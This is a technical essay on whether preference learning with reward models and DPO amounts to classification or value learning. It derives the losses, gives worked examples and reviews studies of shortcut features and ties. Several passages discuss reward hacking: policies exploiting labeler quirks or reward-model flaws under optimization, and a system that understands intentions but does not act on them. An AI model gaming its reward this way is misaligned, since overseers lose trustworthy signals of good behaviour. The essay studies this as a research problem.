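# Is preference learning classification or value learning?

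## How preference learning works and what the question asks

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. A person, or sometimes another AI model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes a language model more likely to produce responses like the marked ones. Developers use it for qualities that a program cannot check as it would a sum or a piece of code, such as whether a story is engaging or a reply is tactful. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

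People describe the result of preference learning in three ways. Some say it teaches a model human values. Others say it trains a classifier, a function that sorts responses into likely winners and likely losers. A third view is that it mostly selects among dispositions the model already acquired in pretraining on a large body of text. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the procedure, which is short enough to work through by hand.

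### Collecting the pairs

Preference learning starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so the method yields many comparisons for little labor, and the team used it on some 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The training labels followed a somewhat different standard from the researchers' own. The instructions for labeling training data put helpfulness to the user first, while those for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first,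 because that was what the researchers really cared about.

Collection has since become more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Two models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team discarded every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three ratings that were closest together, or dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Pairs that averaged to a tie stayed in the published data, but the team did not train reward models on them.

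The filter removes the cases people disagreed on most, on the grounds that the tasks were too subjective or the annotators had missed something. It also makes the remaining labels look very reliable. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but that figure covers only the pairs left after filtering.

Annotators also differ in what they judge. The HelpSteer3 guidelines have them rate correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness before they rank anything. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric. Both methods produce "preferences", and the training that follows treats them the same way.

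The same person may also choose differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and picked the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if many pairs are close calls.

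Most of this detail disappears before training. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the graded judgment to "chosen" and "rejected". The standard loss does not use the written reasons, the separate ratings, or the strength of the preference. Some pairs involve no human judge. A developer can prompt a model twice, once with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without, and have a few lines of code mark the compliant response as chosen.

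### From pairs to a score

A reward model learns from the pairs to score any response, including responses no annotator has seen. Developers usually build one from a language model that has already been trained to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They replace the model's last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt and the response and produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the final token. The linear layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the usual software for this follows a standard template for sequence classification.

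Training requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which analysts have used to rank sports teams. It gives every item a hidden strength, and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

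P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the pairs. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

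*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions about people. Each response to a prompt has one true score. Each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias added, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. The model therefore treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale. If half the annotators like jokes and the other half hate them, the model can represent this only as a near-tie.

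Sun and colleagues also point to an important difference from sport. A football team plays many matches, so an analyst can estimate its strength from its own record. A response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from properties it shares with other responses in the data. Longer answers may have won more often, and so may accurate ones, or ones with a warm opening line. The rest of the dispute is about which of these shared properties the network ends up using.

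Reward models built this way predict choices about as well as annotators predict each other. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the held-out group.

### From the score to the policy

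The policy is the language model that writes the responses. In RLHF it generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective has two parts:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is the response. The reference is normally the same language model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. The constant β sets how strongly the formula penalizes this divergence.

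*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on the kind of responses it trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues likewise included the penalty in InstructGPT to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

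This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. A small β makes the best policy strongly favor a response whose score is only modestly higher. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, as before. The best policy writes the higher-scoring response about 2.2 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 3,000 times as often when β is 0.1.

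Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around this by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It therefore cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model:

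loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / ref(rejected|x)])

So a developer can train the policy directly on the pairs, without fitting a separate reward model or generating new responses during training. The score is β log(π / ref), which researchers call the implicit reward. They call a model that scores responses this way an implicit reward model, and one that uses an added linear layer an explicit reward model.

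For one pair with β = 0.1, suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, so the policy makes it about 7.4 times as probable as the reference does. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so the policy makes it about one-twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the preference probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62. The next training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, here 0.38. Pairs for which the model already gives the correct order a high probability barely change it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

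Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of the same course that most openly available "aligned" models in early 2023 had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, and that it took people until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Two models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted a lot of research. DPO matters to the present question mainly because it produces one network that both scores and writes responses, whereas RLHF with a separate reward model produces a network for each job, and both can be examined.

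### What the two terms mean

Classification means learning, from labeled examples, a function that assigns new inputs to one of a fixed set of classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Preference learning fits this definition because its input is a pair of responses and its classes are "the first is better" and "the second is better". The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes reward-model training as constructing a classifier. Sun and colleagues show that it reduces to training a classifier with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and argue that an off-the-shelf classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model if it puts responses in the right order. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training it is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, an equivalence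 statisticians had worked out by 1973. Rafailov and colleagues also call the DPO loss a classification loss.

Value learning comes from a different literature, with larger ambitions. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks how to build a very capable machine that learns what to value and then acts on it. The paper is the last of six setting out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Soares starts with a machine whose goal is to cure cancer. That goal, as stated, doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Since nobody can write down everything that matters, Soares considers teaching the machine by example. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the system would generalize from those labels to classify other outcomes, much as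 an image recognizer classifies images.

Classification is therefore part of value learning, but Soares argues that it is not enough, for two reasons. First, a value learner has to keep track of what its labels refer to as its model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, and they label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a better physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, a classifier that looks for atoms as basic objects may find no carbon anywhere. Second, a system can fully understand what people intended and still not act on it, much as humans understand why natural selection made sex pleasant and use contraceptives anyway.

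Inverse reinforcement learning, a neighboring field, tries to infer values from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in 2000 and tried to recover the reward function from the behavior. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identifies degeneracy as the main obstacle, meaning that many different reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of the project. The goal is an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about" accurately enough that a system maximizing it could improve the world beyond what people could manage alone, whereas a system that imitated people could at best match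 them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, links earlier work to present practice. It proposes learning a reward function that captures the user's intentions (the "What?") and then training a policy to maximize it (the "How?"). The paper explicitly assumes that a system can learn user intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. It sets aside the question of whose intentions should count.

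InstructGPT has the same two-part design, but Ouyang and colleagues claim less for it. They write that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) are more skeptical. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, they regard a reward model as a target for optimization and doubt that it represents human values accurately. They also warn that "value" in this field can mean either a number in the equations of reinforcement learning or a moral or ethical principle.

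Here a value is a standard, such as honesty or fairness, that people use across many situations to judge conduct or outcomes as better or worse. People dispute whether picking the better of two chatbot answers expresses a value in this sense. Value learning means acquiring a value from evidence about people, in a form that also guides evaluation or action in situations the evidence did not cover. This definition does not exclude classification, since a system trained as a classifier could learn a value, though it could also learn something else.

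### Three questions in one

"Is preference learning classification or value learning?" runs together three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

What is the loss? Anyone can settle this on paper, and the derivations above do so: it is a classifier's loss on pairs.

The function the model learns determines the score it would give to any response, including responses quite unlike those in its training data. The loss does not settle which function that is. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woodland. It did extremely well on photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The photographers had taken the empty scenes on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to measure brightness. A tank detector and a brightness detector would have had the same loss on the original photographs,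 so only new photographs could distinguish them.

One question is what the model represents internally and which of that information it uses to produce its scores. Two networks can give nearly the same scores through different internal computations, and a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. For example, a probe, which is a simple function that reads a property from a model's internal activations, might detect dishonesty in a reward model quite reliably even though the model's score depends on the response's length.

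Much of the disagreement comes from answering one of these questions and drawing a conclusion about another. "It is only a classifier" is true of the loss but leaves open what the learned function is. "It scores honest answers higher" describes the function on the tested answers without explaining why it scores them that way. The last two questions arise separately for the reward model and the policy. Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage of their approach that one can check each on its own.

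### Four tests

Four tests are relevant to the claim that a reward model has learned to value honesty. None of them checks whether the model is a classifier, and a classifier could in principle pass all four.

A reward model's score should follow the value, such as honesty, when surface features vary. Surface features are properties of a response's form, such as length, formatting or tone, that can change without changing its substance. A tester can write an honest and a dishonest answer, produce short and long versions of each, with and without bullet points, and check whether the honest one keeps winning. Ordinary accuracy figures do not show this. Wang and colleagues report that in the mathematics problems of RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, the correct responses had their final answer in a typeset box and the incorrect ones had it under a heading, so a scorer that looked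 only for boxes would have passed. However, form is sometimes part of what the user asked for. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators judge verbosity against the prompt, so two answers of equal length can receive different ratings. A reward model fails the test when length changes the score but should make no difference.

The score should also follow the value in new domains. Honesty applies to a medical question, a bug report and a letter of condolence, and a model that has learned it from one of these should recognize it in the others. A difference between the training cases and later ones is called a distribution shift, and *What is ambitious value learning?* lists it among the practical problems that can make a learned utility function invalid. The held-out contractors of Ouyang and colleagues do not show whether the score follows the value in new domains, since they were new people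 judging the same sort of prompts. InstructGPT provides more relevant evidence, because it often followed instructions about code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that it had generalized the notion of following instructions. But they checked this only informally, and GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, which fits the view that training selects abilities a model already has.

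An internal representation of the value should cause the score. After finding one with a probe, the tester has to change it, leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the score moves as it should. Nobody can check the scores on every input, so how the network produces them matters even if one thinks that correct scores everywhere would be enough. A shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it, can hold up across every case the testers try. Examining the network's internals is a way of finding a shortcut before it fails.

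Finally, the score should still follow the value when a policy is optimized against it. This is a stricter requirement than accuracy on a fixed set of responses, because optimization searches for whatever scores highest, however odd. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a recognizer of happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build a machine that produces as much recognized happiness as it can. Even if the recognizer were right about every human who has ever lived, the machine would still do best by mass-producing smiling puppets. Leike and colleagues give the more everyday example of the BLEU score, which researchers commonly use to measure the accuracy of machine translation. A system that optimizes BLEU directly produces degenerate output.

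Using human judges does not remove the difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warns against evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it. Their approval shows that the policy has fitted their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what anyone cares about, and training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in how people label. Developers include the closeness penalty in the RLHF objective because they expect that higher reward model scores will eventually stop corresponding to better responses. The useful measurement is therefore how far a policy can move from the reference model before that happens.

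## The view that preference learning is classification

The claim that preference learning is classification combines a mathematical fact with a prediction. Preference learning uses the same training loss that statisticians have long used to sort things into two classes, which hardly anyone disputes. The prediction is that a model trained with this loss will use whatever features separate winners from losers in its data, including features that have nothing to do with why the winners were better. This doesn't follow from the shared loss without further premises.

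### Logistic regression on differences

Suppose a reward model describes each response with a list of features φ, such as its length and its number of factual errors, and computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · φ. The difference between two scores is then a weighted sum of the differences in features:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = w · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)) = w · Δφ

If the reward is a linear function of a response's features, w · φ, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes −log σ(w · Δφ), where Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with Δφ as the input and without the usual constant term. A constant would favor one position in the pair, but if the probability that the first response is preferred is 0.7, it must become 0.3 when the two responses are swapped.

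Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that DPO reduces to the same thing if the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels within a pair, which leaves

loss = −log σ(β (θ − θ_ref) · Δφ)

where θ holds the policy's weights and θ_ref the reference model's. DPO then amounts to learning how far to move each weight.

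A real language model has no fixed list of features. The last step of an explicit reward model comes close to using one, because the added linear layer performs logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. But training usually adjusts the layers below it too, so the features change along with the weights.

Rafailov and colleagues call the DPO loss a classification loss to recommend it, because training a classifier is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. They don't mean that the method learns something shallow.

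### Other classification losses work too

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea by showing that almost any convex classification loss can be used to train a policy. A binary classifier outputs a number whose sign is its guess. The share of wrong signs changes in jumps, so training can't minimize it by following a gradient. Statisticians instead minimize a convex function of the margin, which is the output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). In the paper, the input is the pair, the label is the annotator's choice, and the output is the scaled difference in log-ratios from the DPO loss. DPO, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) and identity preference optimization (IPO) are earlier methods that fit this description.

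| Method | Classification loss | Loss at margin m | m = 0.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| SLiC | Hinge, from support vector machines | max(0, 1 − m) | 0.50 | 0 |
| IPO | Squared | (m − 1)² | 0.25 | 4 |

The losses differ most on pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, while the squared loss pulls larger margins back down. Tang and colleagues also built new training methods from three more classification losses, including the exponential loss used in AdaBoost.

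Once tuned, the variants performed much alike. On a summarization task judged by an 11-billion-parameter model, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It peaked at a similar level and a similar distance for every loss, though different losses needed different values of β to get there. The hinge loss did about as well as the others, even though it isn't based on a model of how people choose. This suggests that DPO does not owe its success to the Bradley-Terry model of choice, though the evidence comes from only one kind of task.

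### Getting the order right

Sun and colleagues suggest why the choice of loss might matter so little. If a developer samples 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking affects the result. Doubling every score would not change which answer is kept. They conclude that a reward model needs only order consistency, which they define as the probability that the model orders a pair the same way as the annotator.

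A developer wants the model to agree with the true order of the responses, which nobody observes. Sun and colleagues prove a bound that connects agreement with annotators to agreement with the true order. They assume that annotators become more reliable as the true gap between two responses grows, and are never worse than a coin toss. A model that almost always agrees with such annotators will mostly agree with the true order, provided the annotators are almost always right on most pairs.

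Under the formula, a model that agrees with annotators on 99% of pairs is guaranteed to match the true order on only 60%, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are less than about 97% reliable. Below roughly 94% agreement the bound guarantees nothing, and InstructGPT's reward models agreed with contractors about 72% of the time. The bound also assumes that an annotator's reliability depends only on the size of the gap between the two answers, so it can't account for a general preference for long answers. The bound makes the idea precise, but it gives no assurance about reward models trained on ordinary human data.

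Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which take each response separately, learn to predict whether it was a winner or a loser, and use the log-odds of winning as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, each Bradley-Terry model or classifier picked the response it scored highest out of 500. An existing reward model, which had also supplied the training labels, graded the pick. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the team added errors to the labels. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but most human data has more errors than that. Because a reward model stood in for the true reward, the results are evidence about how well each method recovers a given scoring rule, whatever that rule measures.

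The ranking is enough to pick the best of 500, but RLHF also depends on the size of the scores. In the earlier example, two equally likely responses scored 1.2 and 0.4, and the best policy at β = 1 wrote the better one 2.2 times as often. Doubling the scores keeps the order but raises that ratio to 5.0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified policy, that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model with the first can improve the policy much more slowly than one with the second. The slower model scores the policy's initial responses too close together.

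A low loss does not guarantee the right order either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider two responses so similar that no network in the class under study can give them more than slightly different scores. If the largest possible difference is 0.01, the best achievable loss is 0.688, while a model that has learned no order and gives every response the same score gets 0.693. They prove that, for this reason, no standard loss has a useful general guarantee unless training enforces a minimum margin. Their proof concentrates all the data on such similar responses, where a wrong order would usually do the least harm, so the result is better read as a limit on what can be guaranteed than as a prediction that training will fail.

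For a policy trained directly with DPO, the gap between fitting labels and writing good answers is wider. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that the only measure of a policy grounded in preference data alone is a form of win rate, the chance that its answer beats a competitor's. Lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate. Methods that optimize win rate directly have stronger theoretical support, but Zhang and Ranganath found that these methods underperform in practice because they are hard to optimize. So "classification" describes how DPO fits its data better than it describes what developers want from the policy.

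### The shortcut argument

None of this shows which features a model will use to get the order right, but many researchers expect it to use superficial ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, write that reward models "often exploit superficial shortcut cues rather than learning true response quality". The argument for this view has three premises: using any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, surface features predict the label, and surface features are easy to learn.

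A small calculation illustrates the first premise. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model can see only which response is longer. It gives the longer one a score w higher than the other. The average loss is

−0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

which is lowest when σ(w) = 0.6, so w = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The loss falls from 0.693, the value for a model that gives every pair even odds, to 0.673. That is a gain of only 3%, but nothing in the loss counts against taking it. The formula contains the label and the two scores, and no term for why the annotator chose as they did.

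There is good evidence that surface features predict labels in some data. *UNMASK* (2026) presents an automated search for text features that predict a label and applies it to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. The search found predictive features in five of the six subsets, mostly structural ones such as length thresholds and counts of list items. None of 95 candidate features passed in the sixth subset, which tests following precise instructions. How the developer picks the pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach preferences about format but not subtle truthfulness.

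Moya, Semendinger and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary classifiers to support the premise that such features are easy to learn. Gradient descent tends to fit simple features first, and these can then starve harder ones of gradient. This happens because each pair is weighted by the probability the model gives to the wrong order, which starts at 0.5. Once the model relies on a cue that is right 99% of the time, the weight drops to about 0.01 on the pairs the cue gets right, so the model learns little more from them. With a 60% cue, like length in the example, the weight drops only to 0.4, so starvation should be a serious problem mainly with strong cues.

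If all three premises hold, the model should end up using surface features. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for log-linear policies whose scores stay close together. They call a feature spurious if changing it alone would not change anyone's preference. Such a feature generally gets nonzero weight, even with unlimited data, if winners have more of it on average or if it correlates with a feature that does affect preferences.

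The word "generally" matters here because the premise about cues that predict the label is too simple as stated. Suppose annotators pick the correct answer over the incorrect one 75% of the time, regardless of length, and the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. Annotators then prefer the longer response in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of pairs, as before. A model given only length assigns it a weight of 0.405. If the model is also given correctness, it assigns correctness a weight of log 3 = 1.10 and length a weight of zero, because length adds nothing once correctness is known. This example meets both of the theorem's conditions, and their effects cancel.

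In practice a model will recognize correctness imperfectly. If it judges correctness accurately on 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the best weight on length is 0.30. So a shortcut gets weight to the extent that it adds information about the label beyond what better features provide. Training can also put weight on length before the better features dominate. At the first step, each feature's weight moves in proportion to the average difference in that feature between winners and losers, which here is 0.5 for correctness and 0.2 for length.

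The team's experiments are consistent with this view. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a small neural network trained on artificial data and then tested with the correlation between the spurious features and true value reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The team also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but details such as lobby size were almost perfectly correlated (0.99) with the right answer. The model's accuracy was 92% on pairs like those in training, 74% when the team removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it.

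The language model did use the shortcut, but it was still right more often than not when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, even though the shortcut had been nearly as good a guide in training as the truth. One possible reason is that a pretrained model has already learned that people like cheap hotels near where they need to be. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but it is a reason for caution about the premise that surface features are easier to learn, because what is easy to learn depends on what the network has already learned.

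### What the loss leaves open

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the winner assigned at random. This remedy is also a good test of how much the loss determines. Favoring either response in a tie raises the loss more when the label disagrees than it lowers the loss when the label agrees, so a model does best by scoring the two equally. When ties that differed strongly in the spurious features made up 30% of the data, accuracy on the reversed hotel pairs rose from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 92%.

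The choice of ties matters as well. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model on pairs from a safety dataset in which the safe response always won and usually contained more emojis. They then tested it on pairs where the safe response usually contained fewer. The model was right on 59.3% of these test pairs when trained with 500 ties picked at random, and on 68.4% when trained with 500 ties picked because the model had scored their two responses furthest apart. The classification loss was the same in both cases, so the model learned a different function because the data changed.

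Training a model as a classifier also doesn't imply that its internal representations capture only superficial cues. Next-word prediction is classification too, with every word in the vocabulary as a class and the same cross-entropy loss, and people don't infer from this that language models learn only such cues. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces how concepts that no label mentions emerge in a model's representations from data on which words follow which contexts. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that, under specific assumptions about how the data arise, an ordinary classifier recovers the hidden variables behind them, up to a linear transformation. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) notes that a well-known theory of classifiers instead predicts that training with a single correct label per example erases such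 structure, yet language models trained in effectively this way learn it.

The comparison with next-word prediction is limited because preference labels contain far less information. Each label is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit. The 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3 therefore carry at most five kilobytes of human judgment, about the size of two pages of plain text. A network could hardly build a rich understanding of honesty from that alone. If a reward model has such an understanding, most of it must have come from pretraining, and the preference labels can only have connected it to the score.

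The classification view is therefore a complete account of the loss. On this view, a surface feature will affect the learned function's score whenever it helps predict the label and the model has no better feature for doing so. Finding out whether length or formatting meets that condition in a particular reward model requires measurement. The view leaves open what the model represents internally and which of those representations it uses to produce its scores.

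## The view that preference learning is value learning

Economists estimate how much people want each option by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the reward model's loss as the maximum-likelihood fit of a binary logit, a standard economic model of choice between two alternatives. The claim that preference learning is value learning starts from this reading of the loss. On this reading, annotators judge responses by some standard, their choices are noisy evidence of that standard, and the reward model's score estimates how well each response meets it.

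### Choices as measurements of utility

Random utility theory assumes that a person attaches a fixed utility to each option but perceives it with random error, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine how work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce led to a practical way of estimating such models. Researchers first used these models to study how people tell similar stimuli apart and choose transport in cities.

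Take a patient choosing between two doctors. One spends 25 minutes with each patient and explains the diagnosis. The other is equally competent but finishes in 10 minutes, and has a waiting time 25 minutes shorter. The patient picks the doctor who explains if

u(explains) + ε₁ > u(quick) + ε₂

where u is the utility and ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show where the Bradley-Terry model comes from. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of this choice is exactly σ(u(explains) − u(quick)). So if the patient picks the doctor who explains 73% of the time, the difference in utility is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. Like a reward score, a utility has no absolute level until someone fixes the utility of one reference option.

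An analyst can also attach utility to the properties of the options. Suppose many such choices give estimates of +0.10 per minute of explanation and −0.02 per minute of waiting. The doctor who explains then scores 1.5 higher for the longer consultation and 0.5 lower for the longer wait, which is the same difference of 1.0. The estimates also imply that this patient would wait five more minutes for one more minute of explanation, and they predict choices between doctors the patient has never met. Being able to make such predictions is a good reason to take the value-learning view seriously, since extending to new cases is part of value learning.

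The method assumes that preferences are complete, so that the patient can rank any two doctors, and transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate transitivity. The method also assumes that errors are random, though their exact distribution matters less. Sun and colleagues point out that errors that follow a bell curve lead to a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. But many human errors are systematic. If a confident manner regularly misleads patients about how good a doctor is, the estimate will count confidence as something they want.

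Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the differences between true rewards under such assumptions. Because a response rarely appears in more than one comparison, they assume that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response. If a suitable network is trained close to the lowest possible loss, its estimates of these differences approach the true values as the number of comparisons grows.

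At realistic sizes the theorem guarantees very little. The main factor in its error bound is the number of comparisons raised to a negative power that approaches zero as the embedding gets longer. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers and a moderately smooth reward, a million comparisons shrink this factor by only about 1%. Small errors in estimated probabilities also matter more when choices are lopsided. Mistaking a 50% choice for a 51% one shifts the estimated difference in utility by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% shifts it by 0.70. Real reward models may do much better than a worst-case bound, but then something other than the theorem must explain their success, such as an embedding that already contains most of the answer.

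The choices may also not reflect any single utility. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in this case the best scores under the training objective are those whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. They tested this with artificial preferences that no score could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when a true score existed. In both cases, the learned scores approached the best available fit. A reward model will therefore produce a single scale whether or not the annotators shared one, and with many annotators that scale partly reflects how the developer sampled and pooled their choices.

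Even perfect recovery of the "true reward" would not show that a model had learned people's values, because in these theorems the term means whatever consistently drives people's choices. If annotators always favoured longer answers, length would be part of the true reward, and an ideal reward model would reward it too.

### Concepts the model already has

Preference labels may carry enough information to pick out honesty from the concepts a network already has, even if they carry too little to teach it from scratch. Suppose a pretrained model represents 1,000 concepts that people might use to judge responses, and annotators' choices agree with one of them 73% of the time. Identifying one concept among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A label that reliable carries at most 0.16 bits, so identifying the concept takes at least about 63 well-chosen comparisons. Real annotators follow several overlapping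 concepts at once, which raises the number, but preference datasets contain tens of thousands of pairs.

Beren Millidge makes a similar argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Since a small added layer is often enough to make a reward model, Millidge infers that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about.

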